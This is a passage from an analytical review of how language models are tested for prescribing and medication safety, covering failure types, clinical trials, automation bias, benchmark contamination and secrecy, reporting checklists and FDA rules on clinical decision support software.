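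|---|---|---|
| Acting without finding out more | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without allowing for the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs near the end of life |
| Misunderstanding how British practices prescribe | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as a duplicate |
| Getting the facts wrong | 25 | Describing an angina drug as an opioid |
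| Choosing the right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. This is probably because guidelines and textbooks state which drugs to prescribe for heart failure, and a model can learn this from them. Clinicians learn largely at work when to leave those drugs out or how to make up an unusual dose, and they seldom write it down.

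The records also lacked some of the context. The model urged doctors to start insulin at once for a woman with type 1 diabetes because her record listed none. She must already have been getting it, probably through a hospital, since she could not have survived without it.

The instructions may have added to the problem, since they required definite action and a referral to a specialist alone did not count as a remedy. But the model made both mistakes even though the instructions included the facts that doctors often combine two tablet strengths to reach a dose and that it should consider whether a patient was near the end of life.

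The division between facts and context is not always clear. The perindopril case counts as a failure of context, but recommending a tablet that nobody makes is also a factual error, like the formulations that GPT-4o invented. The 51 cases of acting too soon include nine in which the model missed a danger, such as methotrexate without the folic acid that limits its side effects. Even if some cases belong in another category, connecting the model to a drug database would probably not prevent most of the failures.

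A clinician also judged how much harm each failure would have caused if someone had followed the advice without checking it. About 48% of the failures would have caused no harm and 44% mild harm. Another 7.5% could have caused moderate harm, and one, the abrupt withdrawal of the heart drug verapamil, could have caused severe harm. About 14 failures among 277 patients, or one for every 20 patients, could therefore have caused moderate or severe harm. The rate of serious harm could be higher in intensive care, where there is less time to notice a mistake than in reviews of long-term drugs.

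The model did worst on patients taking the most drugs, who are also those who most need a review. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more.

### Comparisons with what doctors prescribed

Researchers can also use old records to compare a model's choices with those of the doctors who treated the patients. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations in the Emergency Department* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo the notes from 10,000 emergency visits and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. On average, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 8% lower than a resident physician's, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 24% lower. Both models recommended these interventions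 too often, with high sensitivity but low specificity.

In a newer study, the model recommended antibiotics more sparingly than the doctors did. In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) studied 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024, most of them for pneumonia. An OpenAI model chose antibiotics for each patient's first 24 hours, when doctors usually don't yet know which bacterium is responsible. The model made these choices long after the admissions, so they didn't affect anyone's care.

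The main measure was how often a regimen broke a rule against antibiotic overuse. Hospitals try to save certain antibiotics for severe or resistant infections, and the researchers counted a violation if a regimen included one of these drugs without a recorded reason related to severity or resistance. The doctors' regimens broke the rule in 17.0% of admissions and the model's in 4.9%.

This measure detects only one kind of mistake. A program that recommended plain amoxicillin for everyone would never break the rule, but some patients could die because the drug did not work on their infection. The doctors may also have had good reasons that the rule did not account for, for example if a patient looked much sicker than the recorded numbers suggested.

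Antonie and colleagues could check for undertreatment in only 158 admissions, because the other two thirds had no laboratory results that showed whether each regimen was active against the patient's infection. The model's regimen was active in 110 of the 158 and the doctors' in 97. In these patients, at least, undertreatment does not explain the model's low rate of violations. However, the researchers gave the model a summary of the hospital's resistance data, which may have included results from some of the same patients.

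In 70% of admissions, the model recommended none of the antibiotics that the doctors ordered. All of these recommendations would have been scored as wrong on a benchmark that uses doctors' orders as its answer key, such as RxEval, yet the model did better than the doctors on both of this study's measures. How the patients would have fared on the model's regimen is unknown because none of them received it.

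### A pharmacist and a model together

Most hospitals intend a clinician to check a model's advice, so they need to know how well the two perform together. They can't work this out from the separate scores alone. Suppose a pharmacist and a model each find 80% of prescribing errors, independently of each other. If the pharmacist reviews every order as carefully as before and also acts on the model's correct warnings, the pair finds 96% of the errors. If the pharmacist looks only at the orders that the model flags, and recognizes 80% of the errors among them, the pair finds 64%, which is fewer than the pharmacist would find alone.

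The danger in the second arrangement is overreliance, which psychologists also call automation bias. People accept wrong advice that they would have rejected without the software, and they stop looking for problems that it has not flagged. Overreliance is the opposite of alert fatigue, but a tired clinician could show both, dismissing pop-up warnings and then accepting a fluent paragraph that contains the wrong dose.

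*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested pharmacists working with a language model, though on written cases. Researchers in Singapore prepared 40 cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 errors in total. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

| | All errors found | Potentially serious errors found |
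|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | About 44% |
| Model alone | 51% | 52% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 66% |

Together, the pharmacists and the model found 61% of all errors. They would have found about 74% if they had missed errors independently and the pharmacists had accepted every correct warning. Either the pharmacists and the model tended to miss the same errors, or the pharmacists dismissed some correct warnings.

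The pharmacists found 52% of errors in dose or schedule alone, but only 43% with the model. Wrong or missing advice from the model may have led them to pass errors that they would otherwise have caught. If the model had only missed the same errors as the pharmacists, their score would not have fallen.

With only six pharmacists, chance could also explain the drop. The difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so chance could even explain the overall gain. Yet a later Chinese study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, describes the Singapore group's work as showing significantly better detection than either the model or the human reviewer achieved alone.

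According to Seugling, a recent paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that the errors of clinicians and chatbots add up instead of cancelling out. This could easily happen with drug orders. For example, a doctor who wrongly believes a patient has pneumonia might ask a chatbot for the cefepime dose for pneumonia. A correct answer could then make the doctor more confident in the whole plan.

A test of clinicians using the model should include some cases in which testers have deliberately made the model's advice wrong, to measure how often clinicians accept it. It should also measure how often clinicians reject good advice.

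### Trials in which the advice reached prescribers

Only a study in which clinicians can act on a model's advice shows whether it changes treatment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, reports that in 552 of 1,469 visits, clinicians made changes because of the model's advice. They changed the treatment plan in 436 visits, about 30% of the total. In one of these, a clinician adjusted a child's dose of the allergy drug cetirizine to suit their age.

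It is harder to show that such changes improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients are treated by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without GPT-4o in the clinics' record system. The model analyzed what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal along with suggestions, which the officer could ignore.

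The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as an inappropriate prescription. Physicians judged which cases were treatment failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the model group but only 9% in the other.

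The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the model may have helped somewhat or not at all. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The trial found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, but these estimates were very imprecise. Six patients died in the trial. Fourteen patients in the model group died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the other group. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the model. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, according to an estimate in the paper.

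The notes improved more clearly than the outcomes. Experts were more likely to rate the treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the model (adjusted odds 71% higher). Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may be the model's own text. Normand and colleagues describe an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, which found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with a similar tool.

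Fewer errors in the written records did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and others fail to recover for reasons unrelated to the prescription. Most benchmarks compare a model's answers with what experts would have written, so even a much higher score may change patients' health very little.

The trial also found that officers often failed to follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, officers in these clinics must have relied on it too little far more often than too much.

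### Errors reported from tools in use

Doctors are already using products that have not been through a trial like this. OpenEvidence says almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use its software, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Pharmacy. Jessica Bergsbaken and her colleagues at the school found errors in the software's answers, including wrong doses for a heart drug. It also summarized research that did not apply when asked about managing a miscarriage.

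*Article of Interest* (2026), a notice on a Wisconsin librarians' blog, describes the method as a literature review combined with specific questions about drug treatment. It does not state how many questions the team asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Two bad answers out of ten would be alarming, but two out of a thousand might compare well with a busy doctor. Even if the total were known, the error rate would not apply to ordinary use if the team chose questions it expected to be difficult. The review is still good evidence that the tool can make dangerous errors and that its citations do not prevent them.

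*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The article appeared on September 8, 2026, the day the university publicized these errors. The Wisconsin paper had appeared by June, so it covers an earlier version of the product. The newer version may make fewer dosing errors, but a perfect exam score cannot show this. According to Seugling, when OpenEvidence offered in December to connect its software to patient records, the announcement contained no data on accuracy or outcomes.

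Vendors publish some comparisons. In October, Doximity reported that its dose-checking tool made fewer errors than general AI models (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). A hospital would want an outside group to repeat the test, as with Epic's sepsis model.

Errors can also enter a record before anyone asks a model about drugs. AI scribes are programs that write up consultations. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that these programs had recorded wrong drug names and diagnoses. A model that later reviews the patient's medication could give sound advice about a drug the patient has never taken.

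Hospitals cannot rely on users to report every problem. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used for 14,910 conversations over five months. Users gave less feedback than during the one-month pilot with 28 physicians, so a drop in reports may not mean that there are fewer problems.

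The case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which he bought online. Three months later he came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he later hallucinated. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range.

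The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide poisoned him. The link to ChatGPT is less certain, because the doctors never saw his conversation. He might have asked about cleaning products, in which bromide can be a reasonable substitute for chloride, or he might have ignored a warning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

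A case report can show that a type of harm is possible and suggest how it happens, but it can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It also can't show whether the man would have found the same idea on a website. Journals publish few reports of patients whom a chatbot stopped from taking something dangerous, so published cases are one-sided.

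Test designers can still use a single case. They can ask a model in twenty ways what to eat instead of table salt and count how often it suggests bromide without a warning. This would give them a rate for those questions, which they could compare across models.

### The cost of waiting

While a model is being tested, prescribers keep making errors that it might have caught. Normand and colleagues report estimates of up to 22,000 deaths a year from these errors in the UK, and say that the NHS lacks the staff to carry out all its planned medication reviews. Huang and colleagues report that pharmacists in China handle hundreds to thousands of prescriptions a day. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

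The Singapore researchers suggest that hospitals with too few pharmacists could have the model screen all orders and send only the flagged ones to a pharmacist. In their own test, the model alone missed 48% of the potentially serious errors, so a hospital whose pharmacists now review every order could become less safe by switching to this system. A hospital with no review would clearly benefit from catching the other 52%, provided that staff could cope with the false alarms and doctors did not become less careful.

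The Kenyan trial allows a rough estimate of the effect of waiting. Its best estimate is that the model leads to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. For a health service with a million visits a year, the best estimate implies that a year's wait would mean about 5,000 failures that the model could have prevented. At the unfavourable end of the range, waiting would instead prevent 1,000. These figures count treatment failures rather than deaths, and the trial was far too small to show whether the model saves lives. The claim that delay leads to deaths is therefore plausible but unproven for this kind of tool.

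The trial may also understate the benefit at other clinics. Its clinics already audited their care and gave staff regular feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than a clinic without such checks. But such a clinic would also be less likely to notice bad advice.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower in the model group. These figures leave out the cost of building, connecting and maintaining the system.

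Testing does not have to delay use by much. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in less than three months, and about half of them were treated by officers who had the model. A health service that cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once could choose the first clinics at random and compare them with those still waiting for it. A benchmark takes even less time to run once clinicians have written it. The objection about delay therefore applies mainly to long trials and slow approval, and much less to public tests before use.

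Health services can also use older tools while they wait. A review found that medication safety processes in general practice were 46% more likely to improve with digital tools, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors*. In PINCER, an established example, pharmacists search patient records for known types of hazardous prescribing and help practices correct it. More than 40% of the studies in the review reported obstacles such as alert fatigue. Switching a tool off because of its alerts can also be risky. In January 2026, NHS England described a case in which disabling a decision-support system may have contributed to a patient's death from a paracetamol overdose.

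## What has to be published for others to check a result

A hospital that chooses a model by its published score has to trust the people who ran the test, unless someone else can repeat it. To do so, a second team needs the following from the first:

| What to publish | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The cases, word for word | Nobody can tell whether they were easy, unrealistic or already online |
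| The reference answers, with their source and date | A model may lose points for following newer guidance |
| The annotators' qualifications, and how often they agreed at first | Readers cannot separate wrong answers from disputed ones |
| The full prompts, including standing instructions | The same model may behave very differently for the second team |
| The exact model version, the test date and any connected search or database | The score may belong to a different product |
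| Settings such as temperature | The second team's answers may vary more, or less, for no visible reason |
| The number of runs per case, and how the team combined them | One lucky run may pass for typical performance |
| The raw outputs | Nobody can check the grading or weigh the errors by harm |
| Funding, and the researchers' employers | Readers may not notice that a company tested its own product |

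A score can be useless if the prompt isn't published with it. GPT-4 accepted every request based on false claims about drug names under one prompt and refused nearly all of them under another. Either result would mislead a hospital that didn't know which prompt was used.

Test dates matter because models change faster than journals publish. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* received the intensive care study by Chase and colleagues in March 2025 and published it that November, about two years after the tests. Readers can tell that the models are old because the paper names them, whereas the results would have looked current if it had said only "ChatGPT".

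Readers can redo the scoring if they have the raw outputs. The paper includes the counts behind its percentages, so readers can tell how much GPT-4o's formulation score depends on the scoring method. If the 290 lists were also published, a pharmacist could check which invented products would delay a patient's treatment.

Most of these details take little effort to publish. The abstract of *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* gives PsiBench's test dates (April 21 to 23, 2026) and its temperature of 0.2, or the company's default where users cannot change the setting. It also reports 59,040 evaluations, which equals 492 scenarios × 40 models × 3 runs, so no runs are missing from the total. The cases and raw outputs are harder to publish because they can leak into training data, identify patients or contain text that belongs to a publisher.

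### What researchers disclose in practice

The TRIPOD-LLM checklist, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covers most of what researchers need to publish for others to check a result. It extends a reporting standard for predictive models to language models. Its 19 main items and 50 subitems cover a paper from title to discussion. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the others depend on the study's design and task. Researchers can complete the checklist and state where the paper covers each item, as *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026) does.

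Reviews of published studies suggest that this is unusual. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied the checklist to studies of kidney medicine. Many did not report their prompts or how they had set up the model, and few shared their code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) covers eight studies. None printed its prompts in full, three did not describe them at all, and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM. Some of these studies may be older than the checklist.

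A study can follow the checklist and still be weak. For example, researchers who ask the model each question once and say so have reported their method properly, but their score comes from a single run.

Poor reporting also makes it hard to tell what kind of evidence exists. A *JAMA* review, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), covered 519 studies from 2022 to 2024. Only 5% used real patient data. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. In the review's preprint, Bedi, Liu and colleagues name writing prescriptions as an understudied task. Although a prescribing error can kill a patient, they class the task as administrative work, together with billing codes.

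The 5% describes studies that are now at least two years old. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) found that 24.1% of 187 studies of eye medicine used real patient data. Another 25.7% gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell, so the true share could be from 24% to 50%. Because these figures cover only one specialty, they can't show whether medicine as a whole has improved.

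### A review of 56 medical benchmarks

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the benchmarks themselves. They found 482 candidate papers from January 2018 to July 2025 and narrowed them to 56 benchmarks. They then scored each benchmark on 46 criteria covering its design, data, software, validation and upkeep.

Each benchmark received 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion. GPT-4o, with web search, proposed a score from the benchmark's paper and documentation. One of three language-processing researchers then checked the evidence and set the final score, choosing the lower score if the documentation was vague. The three discussed uncertain cases. Before they started, all three scored the same five benchmarks and agreed well (kappa 0.78).

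| Failing | Benchmarks, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| No test of how models handle uncertainty | 51 (91%) |
| No test of whether small changes to a question upset the model | 50 (89%) |
| Contamination not dealt with | 49 (88%) |
| No clear plan for maintenance | 45 (80%) |
| Cases not diverse or representative enough | 37 (66%) |
| No public channel for feedback | 35 (63%) |
| No clear audit or expert review of the data | 31 (55%) |
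| No licence stating how others may use it | 22 (39%) |

More than half of the benchmarks (57%) reported only single-run results. Only one benchmark offered any evidence on whether its scores match performance in real clinical work.

The figure of 49 benchmarks for contamination is doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, the makers of 45% of the benchmarks never mention the problem, 48% looked for it without fixing it, and 7% looked for it and fixed it. These percentages correspond to 25, 27 and 4 benchmarks, and no combination of those adds up to 49. Contamination is a common weakness by either count, but a benchmark is more trustworthy if its makers looked for the problem than if they ignored it.

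The paper also reports that 55 of the 56 benchmarks are publicly accessible. This figure doesn't measure how open the field is, because the researchers excluded benchmarks without public data or code. None of the 56 is devoted to medication, so tests of drug orders may do better or worse.

The three researchers saw GPT-4o's proposed score before giving their own, which may have influenced them. They argue that the risk is small because they were checking facts. Their argument is convincing for questions such as whether a benchmark has a licence, but less so for whether its tasks realistically simulate clinical settings, a judgement none of them made as a practising clinician.

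A good checklist score shows that a benchmark's makers documented their work, but their answers may still be wrong. MedCalc-Bench is among the 56, despite its many wrong labels. Chen, Yu and colleagues looked for a link between checklist scores and clinical usefulness, but they used only three benchmarks at a time, which they acknowledge is too few.

### Public questions leak, and secret ones hide mistakes

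AI companies train language models on text from the web, which includes published benchmarks. If a model has seen the questions and answers, it can recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose it gets a share *a* of new questions right and has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the test:

score = *a* × (1 − *c*) + *c*

If a model has memorized the answers to a quarter of the test questions and gets 60% of new questions right, it will score 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 70% on the test. A hospital relying on that score would expect 30 errors in every 100 similar orders but get 40.

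Outsiders can rarely measure *c* because they don't have the training data. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) describes this as a problem that older reporting guidelines for medical AI do not fully address. Chen, Yu and colleagues recommend putting a canary string in benchmark files, a unique piece of text that lets companies recognize the files and leave them out of training. This helps only if companies look for the string and people who repost the questions include it.

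Keeping the questions secret avoids the leak, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Outsiders found the repeated interaction in Doximity's cases and the wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench only because both tests were public.

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 public benchmarks, including MedicationQA, a set of patients' questions about drugs. They published the code and reported where each prompt came from, which models acted as graders and which tested models had no recommended settings.

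They found that their software sometimes marked right answers wrong because of how the answers were formatted. Even GPT-5.1 occasionally wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. They therefore wrote a grading function that accepts an option's letter, its text or both. Anyone who disagrees with this rule can change it and rerun the test.

Some of the newer language models used to grade the open-ended answers could correct poor reference answers, which Warner and colleagues call both a benefit and an issue. These corrections may make the grades more accurate, but outsiders can no longer reproduce the grades from the answer key.

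All 30 benchmarks in *Medmarks* are public, so a model may score well partly because it has memorized answers. Eight of the benchmarks also come with separate training questions, which developers can legitimately use to improve a model. But the model may learn the style of the questions along with the medicine, so its score could rise by more than its usefulness to patients.

PsiBench is much less open. Its abstract describes the method well, but the 492 scenarios do not appear to be public. There is a good case for keeping them secret, because hospitals preparing for the related annual test could adjust their alerts to orders they had seen in advance. But outsiders then cannot check that the 48 "deception" orders are harmless. If some of them are dangerous, models that correctly flagged them received lower specificity scores than they should have.

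### Three ways to protect a test

A neutral organization could keep the whole test private, run every model itself and publish only the results. It could let a few outside pharmacists inspect the cases under a confidentiality agreement. This protects the answers well, but the questions are less secure because many commercial models run only on their companies' servers, which receive every question. The organization therefore needs contracts that forbid those companies from keeping the questions.

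Whoever runs the test also has to limit how many versions of a model a developer can submit. On a test of 400 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If a developer submitted 20 equally good versions and their errors were independent, the best would score about 84% by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but a developer could still raise its score by submitting many versions without improving the model.

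Another approach is to replace the questions regularly, and software can help write the new ones. *PSEBench*, which covers reports of harm to patients rather than drug orders, turned Minnesota's rules on 29 kinds of reportable event into structured lists of conditions. Software then wrote 5,074 cases to fit those conditions, so each case came with a known answer. The same software can also leave out a fact to test whether a model notices that it is missing.

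A medication test could do the same with dosing rules, for example by giving each year's cefepime patients new kidney results. This would work less well for a patient on fifteen drugs, where no written rule gives the answer and pharmacists would have to judge each new case. A new edition may also be easier than the last. Testers can check this by carrying over some secret cases from the previous year and comparing the same model's scores on the old and new cases.

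The third approach is to publish a random sample of the cases and seal the rest. If testers publish 100 of 1,000 cases and pharmacists find five wrong answers among them, outsiders can estimate that the error rate in the sealed cases is probably between about 2% and 11%.

The sample can also reveal contamination. If a model scores 90% on the public cases and 80% on the sealed ones, the gap is about three times its standard error, so the model has probably seen the public cases. A gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Both checks require the sample to be chosen at random, because testers who picked the cases themselves would be tempted to show their best.

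Testers can publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed answer file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. Once they retire the cases, they can release the file so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that nobody changed the answers.

For medication tests, publishing a random sample of the cases and keeping the rest sealed seems best, because it is the only one of the three options that lets any pharmacist check the quality of the answers while the test is still in use. A neutral organization could hold the sealed cases and replace them every year or two. The main drawback is the cost of having pharmacists keep writing cases.

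### Patients' privacy

Real patient records are the most useful source of test cases, but they are the hardest to publish. Even with the name removed, a rare disease, an unusual drug and an admission date may together identify someone. Removing those details too can take away the facts that determine the right dose.

Privacy also limits which models researchers can test. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes MedHELM, a set of 31 medical datasets, some of them private. The team could not send patient data to public online services, so it tested six models available on Stanford's secure system. That system could not run the two small models on eight private datasets, so the team completed 170 of the 186 combinations of model and dataset. Visitors to the results website can examine individual records only from the public datasets.

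Warner and colleagues criticize MedHELM because others cannot repeat much of it. But the alternative may be no test on real records, and evidence from British general practice suggests that such tests find mistakes that exam questions miss.

Controlled access is a reasonable compromise. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, releases sensitive records only to people who complete training and sign an agreement. It hosts *MedVAL-Bench*, which is partly based on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. *MedVAL-Bench* lists the data source and number of physicians for each task. Two physicians worked on its 135 answers to medication questions, and five on its 190 simplified scan findings. But such an agreement may forbid sending the records to an online model, so a team checking the results may need its own secure computers.

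### Reference answers that belong to someone

Many of the reference answers in medication tests come from Lexicomp, Lexidrug or Micromedex, which require a subscription. Outsiders without one cannot check whether a rating was copied correctly or has changed since. Most other medical tests do not have this obstacle. Blotske and colleagues posted their 750 scenarios, so a commercial reference does not always prevent publication, but researchers should agree with the publisher on what they can post before they build a test.

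Free sources of drug interaction data are available but have gaps. *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025) describes DDInter as a collection of interactions from research papers and drug labels, each with a risk rating. DDInter mostly describes interactions in words, without stating how much one drug raises the level of another, which a prescriber needs to know to adjust a dose.

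Regulators' documents are another option. *DART* (2025) turns official Italian drug documents into structured data. In one application, a language model reads summaries of the documents and rates the interaction between each pair of drugs from "absent" to "major". The documents are official, but the ratings come from the model, so a pharmacist would need to review them before they could serve as reference answers.

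*MedGuardBench* avoids some of these problems by releasing its scripts. Its 2,618 pairs of patients and drugs come from four sources: 538 from reports of side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration, 600 from a national health survey, 480 from hospital records in MIMIC-IV and 1,000 from DDInter. Anyone can download the first two sources, and researchers who sign the MIMIC-IV agreement can get its records directly. When a licence forbids republishing a source, testers can still publish their code and a list of record numbers so that others can rebuild the test from their own copy of the data.

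### What vendors publish

Companies that sell clinical tools differ widely in how much they disclose. Cortico, a clinical software company, has published the full test set and scoring code for its test of whether models recognize patients who need prompt care. Its *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* gives the source file for every number and states that the patients are synthetic and that the scores do not show fitness for patient care. The test does not cover drugs, but it shows that a vendor can disclose this much. Doximity has published cases and scoring rules that do cover drugs.

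Some companies publish only a headline figure or none. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* summarizes the *JAMA* findings, including the lack of real patient data, yet the company's December announcement included no accuracy data. Its perfect score on MedQA may partly reflect memorization, because the exam questions have been public since 2021.

Veradigm, a health software company, argues in Medical Economics that clinical AI needs medication information that experts have built and refined over decades. Such information may well make a tool safer, but a hospital needs the tool's error rate to know how much safer.

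Vendors rarely explain why they withhold results, so the reasons given here are partly guesses. Published cases could end up in a competitor's training data. Patients' records are confidential, and some of the text may belong to others. OpenEvidence, for example, has content agreements with *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which may limit what it can reprint. A patient's lawyer could use a published list of dangerous errors in court. A company may also withhold a result because frequent updates have made it out of date, or because the score was poor.

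Some of these are good reasons to keep the cases private, but the first three don't prevent a company from publishing the number of cases, who wrote the answers, the version tested, and the counts of missed dangers and false alarms. The fear of lawsuits does apply to those counts, but a hospital could be sued over the same errors, so it has as much reason to see the counts as the company has to withhold them.

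Outsiders can sometimes test a product without the vendor's help. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* reports a comparison in which a paid platform for clinicians scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.9%) and the medical model Glass Health 4.0 (59%). Such tests cover only the version that anyone can buy or open in a browser. When a hospital connects a tool to its own patient records, only the hospital and the vendor can test the connected system, and their contract may determine whether anyone else sees the results.

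## What regulators have asked for

Three officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have given some support to outside testing. In *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf (2025) wrote that industry and "other external stakeholders" need to do more to assess AI and manage its quality in areas beyond the FDA's remit. Blotske and colleagues, who are pharmacists, quote that sentence at the start of their paper on drug interactions. The sentence does not mention benchmarks, and it is the pharmacists who argue that "assessment" should mean a public test with answers set by clinicians.

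The officials wrote that language models and their uses need special evaluation mechanisms. They also wanted AI tools to be checked repeatedly where they are used. According to MedTech Dive, they warned that the effort of repeatedly evaluating models "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme." They asked for help partly because they doubted that the FDA could do the work alone.

The article is an opinion and does not require anyone to test anything. Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, left office in January 2025, the month the article appeared in print. US law and the agency's later documents are a better guide to what companies must do.

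### When US law treats advice as a medical device

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This depends largely on what the maker claims the product does. A company that sells a chatbot for writing letters and answering general questions is probably not selling a device, even if many customers ask it about medications such as warfarin.

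Software with a medical purpose can still escape regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals, such as heart tracings or readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
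- It works with medical information, such as a single blood result, a guideline or a drug's approved labelling.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions are law, but the FDA's guidance on how it interprets them is not binding. The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 6 to replace one from 2022, and reissued it on January 29. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the FDA to make such large changes without first asking for public comment.

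The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool was exempt only if it offered clinicians a list of options. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics objected that this forced developers to add artificial choices where guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. For example, a tool that calculated the only suitable dose would have had to list unsuitable doses as well.

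The FDA still considers software that gives a specific treatment instruction to be outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

In an earlier note, Covington (2026) points out that the guidance does not explain how to judge when only one option is appropriate, which is a serious gap for drug advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. For many infections, several antibiotics would be suitable. In the Bucharest study,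 the model and the doctors usually chose different antibiotics, so a developer who decides that its software's answer is the only appropriate one may be wrong.

### Three products under the same test

The conditions give different results for a chatbot that advises patients, a tool that suggests doses to clinicians, and software that renews prescriptions:

| Condition for exemption | Chatbot for patients | Dose tool for clinicians | Renewal software |
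|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Usually met | Met if it uses single test results | Usually met |
| Uses medical information | Depends on its sources | Met if it uses labelling or guidelines | Usually met |
| Recommends to a professional | Not met | Met for a list of options; the FDA tolerates one answer if no other is appropriate | Not met |
| Professional can review the basis | Not met | Met if it shows its sources and the decision is not urgent | Not met |

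The chatbot counts as a device because its user is a patient. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance by the consultancy Innolitics, includes the FDA's statement that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The agency does not enforce the device rules for some low-risk products of this kind, but advice to stop an epilepsy drug is not low-risk.

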